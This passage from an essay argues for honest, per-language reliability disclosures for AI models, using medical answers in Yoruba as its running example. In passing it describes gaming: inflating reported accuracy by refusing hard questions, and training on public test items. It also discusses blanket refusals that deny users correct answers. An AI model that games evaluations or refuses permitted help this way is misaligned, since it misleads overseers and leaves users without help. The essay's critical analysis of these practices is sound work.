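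An assistant can also pass questions it is unsure about to a stronger model or a person. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated this with pairs of small models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When they ranked all questions together by confidence, the share passed to the larger model differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Passing on the same share in each language removed the difference with little loss of overall accuracy. But on difficult exam questions, low confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying errors that the larger model could correct. A hospital whose assistant passes such questions to a nurse should therefore check whether Yoruba speakers reach the nurse as often as they need to.

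### How people respond to expressed doubt

Even accurate warnings may have different effects in different languages. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with the start of an AI reply, such as "I think it's", and the person chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

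The researchers separately measured how often GPT-4o was wrong on exam questions when it used a confident phrase. They multiplied the two rates to estimate the risk that someone would rely on a confident wrong answer.

| Language | People relied on confident replies | Confident GPT-4o answers that were wrong | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
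| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o used more hedges in Japanese than in English, but the extra hedges may not protect Japanese speakers. The same people relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is routine in Japanese and conveys less doubt. The risk figures are rough because they combine errors on exam questions with choices about geography trivia, and because they assume that people rely equally on right and wrong answers. GPT-4o is also out of date, but newer models would not change how readers interpret a hedge.

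Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers how confident an AI model seemed from the way it phrased its answers. Japanese speakers read the most confident phrases as less certain than speakers of the other languages. But in a study by Rathi and colleagues, Japanese speakers were the most likely to rely on confident replies. So how certain a phrase sounds may not predict whether people rely on it. Both studies covered only widely spoken languages, so it is unknown how Yoruba speakers would respond.

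A warning should lead people to check wrong answers more often than right ones, not just make them more cautious. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), summarising earlier user studies, reports that hedging made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate. It also describes a study in which showing people the AI's confidence did not improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases in which the AI had low confidence. The mother is in that position if she can't judge the dose herself, so a warning needs to tell her where to check it.

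### Whether to ask in English

Telling people who get poor answers in their own language to ask in English is unreliable as general advice. On the region-specific questions in INCLUDE-2.0, most open-weight models did better in English, but frontier models did better in the original language. Translation errors may explain part of the frontier models' result.

These averages also have many exceptions. Romanou and colleagues looked at the region-specific questions that a model answered correctly in either the original language or English, but not both. Frontier models got 61% to 73% of these questions right in the original language and the rest right in English. A notice advising everyone to use English would mislead many users of frontier models, and one advising against it would mislead users of most open-weight models.

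The best advice also depends on the subject and the model. In the election test, Spanish speakers would have got more complete answers on average by asking in English. On HealMed's exam questions, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in English than in Zulu, while GPT-5.4 did only slightly better.

All these comparisons assume that the user writes English well, and someone who doesn't may also misread the reply. The assistant could translate the question for the user. In Grimbly's study, machine-translating the questions in African languages into English raised accuracy by 9 points for the eight models below 32 billion parameters. The answer would still need translating back, which could get a dose wrong. A provider could test direct answers against translated ones in each language and have the assistant use the more accurate method without asking the user to switch. The assistant could also use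 both methods and show a warning when the answers conflict, though matching answers can still be wrong.

### What warnings cost

If 30 out of 100 medical answers in Yoruba are wrong, a notice shown with every answer also appears with the 70 that are right. People who check a few answers and find them correct may stop reading the notice. There seems to be little direct evidence on how soon this happens with notices about language. People would at least see fewer warnings if they appeared only for subjects where mistakes are dangerous.

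A warning in English may be useless to someone who chose Yoruba because she reads English poorly. If the assistant translates the warning, the translation is likely to be worst in the languages where people most need it. Human translators could instead write and check the warnings, since six short warnings in 42 languages make only 252 texts. The assistant could also read them aloud. Language-detection errors would still send some warnings to the wrong people, so users should be able to change the warning's language.

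Declining does the most harm to people with no alternative. If the assistant declined all 100 medical questions, its users would avoid 30 wrong answers and lose 70 right ones. That may be sensible for a question about a drug dose when a pharmacist is nearby, but a parent far from any clinic might turn to a less reliable source. Mukherjee and colleagues favour declining when a model can't reliably support a language, but want it to offer another option, such as a better-supported language or a person to contact.

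They also point out that a model may understand a language it can't write well. Mirandese, a small language of Portugal, is close enough to Portuguese that a model might follow a question in Mirandese and answer it in Portuguese. This would not help someone who speaks only Yoruba. For her, the hospital could have a nurse and a translator prepare a short Yoruba text on when a feverish child needs urgent care. The assistant would show this text whenever it declines to give a dose.

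## What an honest disclosure would contain

An assistant can warn Yoruba speakers about its medical answers only if someone has measured how often those answers are wrong. The honesty of a disclosure is better judged by what readers come to believe than by whether its numbers are correct, because correct numbers can still mislead. Readers in any listed group should be able to tell roughly how often the assistant will fail them, and readers in an unlisted group should learn that nobody has tested the assistant for their group.

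A provider can test whether its disclosure gives readers accurate expectations by, for example, showing it to 50 Yoruba speakers and asking how many of ten medical answers they expect to be wrong. If testing found that about three in ten were wrong, the disclosure passes if most people say between two and four and fails if most say one, even if the table behind it is accurate. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for reporting tests of general-purpose models and calls for similar studies, which would check whether readers can recognise unsupported claims.

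### What the form needs

A score describes the version the provider tested, and the reader may be using another one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine gave their models versioned names. Only Anthropic's safety documents named a fixed version that customers could also use, and some of their figures were the highest from several internal versions. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed exactly which version the chatbot used. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months. Companies can also change an assistant without changing the model, for example by rewriting its hidden instructions or adding a filter. The form therefore needs the exact version, the test date and the settings, including whether web search was on.

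The disclosure has to state what each score counts. A row labelled "Yoruba" could describe translated exam questions or messages that Yoruba speakers typed on their phones, and such messages often lack tone marks. The disclosure also has to define a failure. If unjustified refusals don't count as failures, a provider can raise its reported accuracy by declining hard questions. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes a similar problem in medicine, where hospitals that must publish some safety figures may discourage high-risk patients from coming.

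Stating whether performance in each language was measured, estimated or never tested helps meet the second half of the honesty test. A blank cell could mean that nobody ran the test or that the provider disliked the result. If the disclosure gives a status for every language on a fixed list, readers don't have to guess.

An honest disclosure would give each measured score with an uncertainty interval and the number of questions behind it, so that readers know how precise the score is. It would also state where the questions came from, so that a hospital could judge whether they resembled its own patients' questions. Within each language, it would report scores by subject, because someone asking about a fever would form the wrong expectation from a general score.

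The worst-group score is for readers who will look at only one figure. It should come with the number of groups measured. Unlike a percentage alone, a list of known failure types helps people decide which answers to check.

The last field gives instructions for reporting an error. Some published scores will be wrong, and the people who can show this are those who see more failures than they expected. Dhar and colleagues want developers to provide a submission form, name the team responsible, and publish their review criteria and deadlines. They found no such structured process for any of the three models they studied.

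### The form for one assistant in six languages

Assistant X is an invented example. Its provider tested version 2.1 in October 2026 with default settings and web search on. An answer failed if it was wrong, left out something the user needed to act safely, was in the wrong language, or was a refusal without good reason. Native speakers marked every answer, and clinicians also marked the medical ones.

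| Language | Everyday questions | Medical advice | Origin of the questions | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Measured: 93% (90–95%), 400 questions | Measured: 90% (87–93%), 400 questions | Speakers in the US and Nigeria | Gives US emergency numbers when the user names no country |
| Spanish | Measured: 92% (89–94%), 400 questions | Measured: 86% (82–89%), 400 questions | Speakers in Mexico | Uses US brand names for medicines |
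| Yoruba | Measured: 78% (74–82%), 400 questions | Measured: 70% (63–76%), 200 questions | Speakers in Nigeria | Sometimes drops "not" from instructions; makes more errors when tone marks are missing |
| Hausa | Estimated: 74% (59–89%) | Never tested | None | Unknown |
| Burmese | Estimated: 71% (56–86%) | Never tested | None | Unknown |
| Tigrinya | Never tested | Never tested | None | Unknown |

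Below the table, the provider states that the lowest of the six measured scores is 70%, for medical advice in Yoruba. It also gives an address for reporting errors and promises a reply within 14 days.

The provider predicted the scores for Hausa and Burmese from results in other languages. Its method was off by six points on average for similar languages, so the ranges in the table are wide. The provider had never checked the method on medical advice, so it left those entries as "never tested". For languages with as little text as Tigrinya, the method's errors were too large for an estimate to be useful.

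Speakers of each language wrote their own questions, so the table is better evidence of how often the assistant fails in Yoruba than of the exact gap between Yoruba and English. Under the honesty test, the failure rate matters more than the gap.

The amount of work is a reasonable objection. Marking the 2,200 answers behind the table at five minutes each would take about 183 hours, plus the time needed to write the questions. A large provider can easily do this for six languages. Two volunteers who release an open model probably can't, but they can enter "never tested" in every row, and that disclosure would pass the honesty test.

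A more serious objection is false precision. The intervals for measured scores account only for chance in which questions the test included, not for markers who misunderstood answers or for questions unlike the ones patients ask. Restaurant hygiene grades have the same weakness. *Fudging the Nudge*, a 2012 study of over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found that New York's inspectors varied so much that its grades were unreliable. The letter on the door hid that uncertainty. Providers can reduce the problem by rounding and by reporting how often two markers agreed, but they should not convert the scores into grades.

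### A sentence, a table and a data file

A user should see one sentence, in their own language and at the moment it matters. For Assistant X, these would include:

- for a medical question in Yoruba: "In tests, about 3 in 10 medical answers in Yoruba were wrong or incomplete, so check any dose with a nurse or pharmacist."
- for a medical question in Hausa: "Nobody has tested this assistant's medical answers in Hausa."
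- for any question in Tigrinya: "Nobody has tested how often this assistant is right in Tigrinya."

The deployer gets the full table. From it, a hospital with Yoruba-speaking patients can see that it needs either a different product or a nurse to check answers, and one with Hausa-speaking patients can see that it would have to run the first medical test of the assistant in Hausa itself.

Researchers need a data file with one row for each answer. Each row would give the model version and settings, the language and subject, the question's author, the answer, its grade, the type of failure and any later correction. With this file, an outsider could recalculate every score, average the results differently, or check whether missing tone marks explain the errors in Yoruba. If the questions came from real patients, the provider would have to remove private details or limit access.

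In *Evaluation Cards*, a project separate from EvalCards, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) have built something similar for existing test results. Their public database covers 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results, with one view for researchers and another for policymakers. It traces each score to the exact part of a test and the scoring rule that produced it. The project's website also has guides for journalists and the general public, and a form anyone can use to report a wrong or missing number.

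The database also shows why the third layer is needed. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

If all the questions were public, developers could train on them, deliberately or by collecting them from the web. The provider of Assistant X could publish 100 of its 400 everyday questions in Yoruba, keep the other 300 private, and report a score for each part. If later versions improve on the public questions but not the private ones, readers should trust only the private score. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or giving private ones to qualified outsiders. They expect this to reduce the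 problem of training on the questions but not eliminate it.

### A misleading version that is entirely true

The provider of Assistant X could summarise the same results like this:

> Assistant X is available in six languages. In the languages tested, it answers 92.7% of everyday questions correctly, weighted by use. Tests found no statistically significant difference between English and Spanish. Native speakers and clinicians marked its medical answers, and accuracy reached 90%. As with any AI system, quality varies by language.

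Every statement is correct. The 92.7% is based on the assumption that English accounts for 88% of requests in the three tested languages, Spanish for 11% and Yoruba for 1%. A Yoruba speaker who read this would probably expect about seven wrong answers in 100 everyday questions and ten in 100 medical ones, but the table shows 22 and 30. A Tigrinya speaker would probably assume that someone had tested the assistant in Tigrinya, which was not one of the three languages.

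"Available in six languages" describes the product, not its testing. The 90% is the English score. With 400 questions in each language, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about five points or more, so the comparison between English and Spanish doesn't show that the assistant performs equally well in both. The last sentence would protect the provider against a complaint but wouldn't help any reader.

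Adding the 70% score for medical advice in Yoruba and naming the three languages with no measured score would fix most of this summary's problems. The summary fails because of what it leaves out, so a rule that only forbids false statements would not prevent it.

### Two existing templates

The original model card and EvalCards each contain part of the form.

| | Original model card (2018) | EvalCards (2025) |
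|---|---|---|
| Groups covered | Groups relevant to the intended use, and combinations of them | A list and count of the languages tested |
| Score for each group | Yes | No |
| Interval | Where possible | No |
| Number of questions per group | No | No |
| Untested groups | A prompt to name relevant groups missing from the test data | No entry |
| Challenging a result | An address for questions and comments | A form, a responsible team and deadlines |

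The model card covers groups better, but a general assistant has no specific intended use to guide the choice of groups, so its developer could complete that part of the card by naming two groups and reporting both scores. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and doubted that standard formats could soon prevent misleading reports of results.

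Dhar and colleagues designed EvalCards for general-purpose models, and their case studies show why even a list of tested languages is useful. Alibaba's release blog for Qwen3 mentioned training in 119 languages but did not make clear which ones Alibaba had tested. The researchers had to look up which languages each cited test covered, and the card they completed for one Qwen3 model lists 63. Google's documentation for Gemini Flash 2.0 listed languages that the model was "trained to work on", and the researchers had to leave the entry for tested languages empty.

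An EvalCard for Assistant X would list English, Spanish and Yoruba and give one score for each test. A Yoruba speaker would learn that someone had tested the assistant in Yoruba, but would not see the result. Dhar and colleagues call the EvalCard format preliminary and want it to stay easy to complete. Adding a score, an interval and a question count for each listed language would take little extra work, because a developer that has tested a language already has those numbers.

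### When the next version arrives

If the provider replaces version 2.1 with version 2.2 in December, the October scores describe an older model, so each "measured" entry should change to "estimated from version 2.1" until the provider repeats the test. The old scores are still informative, but they may be badly wrong for the new model. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, the first version of a tool for detecting abusive comments performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth version did much better.

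Repeating every test after every small change would be wasteful. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A large change in the model's abilities or in how often it refuses requests would require a full new evaluation. A measurable shift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to another part of the product, such as its instructions or search tool, would go into a public log. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

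For Assistant X, the provider could ask the same 50 everyday questions in Yoruba after each change. This would usually detect a fall from 78% to 58% but miss a fall to 73%, so it is a reasonable check between full tests but can't replace them. Outsiders are unlikely to do this repeated testing without more support, because most audits are still one-off, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025).

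### Whether providers fill in forms

Model cards have been common for years, but many have large gaps. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) used keyword searches to analyse 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In October 2022, 74.3% of the cards had a section on training, 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 47% had an evaluation section. Most of the results in the evaluation sections were overall test scores, with no scores for subgroups.

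*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 cards from the same site. It used a much smaller sample and a different definition, so comparing the two studies doesn't show that reporting has improved. Both found that developers document how they built a model more often than they document its weaknesses, so an optional field for untested languages would probably stay empty. A safer form would show "never tested" for each language until the provider enters a result.

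Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards affect how many people use a model. One of them spent about 40 minutes per model writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Average weekly downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models, while a comparison group showed no significant change. For the other 26 models, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group. Even a clear rise would show only that documentation attracts users, not that anyone chose a more suitable model.

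### Whether readers act on what they learn

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that laws requiring companies to inform people usually fail. They reviewed research on loans, medical consent, contracts and other areas. Disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it faithfully, and readers notice it, understand it and use it in an unfamiliar decision. In a 2014 summary of their book, Ben-Shahar writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

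One harm they describe is that disclosure can displace better regulation. A regulator might accept a notice that three in ten medical answers in Yoruba are wrong when it should have required the provider to fix or withdraw the product. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that they ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. Their argument is still a good reason to expect little from the user's sentence alone. It applies less to a hospital's purchasing staff, who compare products as part of their job.

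The more favourable evidence also suggests aiming disclosure at purchasing staff. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) compared 15 American disclosure systems and found that some were highly effective and others were not. In the successful ones, the new information became part of everyday decisions, both for the people who read it and for the organisations that published it. Investors use company accounts when they trade, for example, and companies watch how investors react. A hospital could create a similar routine by requiring a measured score for each of its main languages before it signs a contract. Providers might then start testing their assistants in those languages to win customers.

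Weil and colleagues add that organisations sometimes improve before the public reacts. Some chemical companies, for example, cut their pollution when they had to report it. So disclosure could help the mother with the feverish child even if she never reads it.

The evidence for disclosure's best-known success is weaker than it first looked. Los Angeles County began grading restaurants' hygiene in 1998, and an influential study credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grading began. The original method gave nearly the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The paper did not re-examine the original study's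 other findings, that inspection scores rose and customers' choices changed.

*Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2018) found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. This suggests that customers respond to information they see while choosing, which supports putting the user's sentence inside the conversation. But unlike a diner, who can easily pick another restaurant, a Yoruba speaker may have no better assistant to switch to.

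The most relevant evidence comes from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), the follow-up to the *Gender Shades* audit of face-labelling products. It reports that all three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The researchers had not shared the test photographs, so the companies are unlikely to have trained on them. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Nobody had measured those two products earlier, so they may also have been improving.

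In that case, outsiders ran the test, named competing companies side by side and attracted press coverage. A provider that fills in its own form faces less pressure. Outside testers of general assistants also face a legal obstacle, because six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legally protecting public-interest testers who disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. With that protection, a university could test Assistant X in Tigrinya and publish the missing score.
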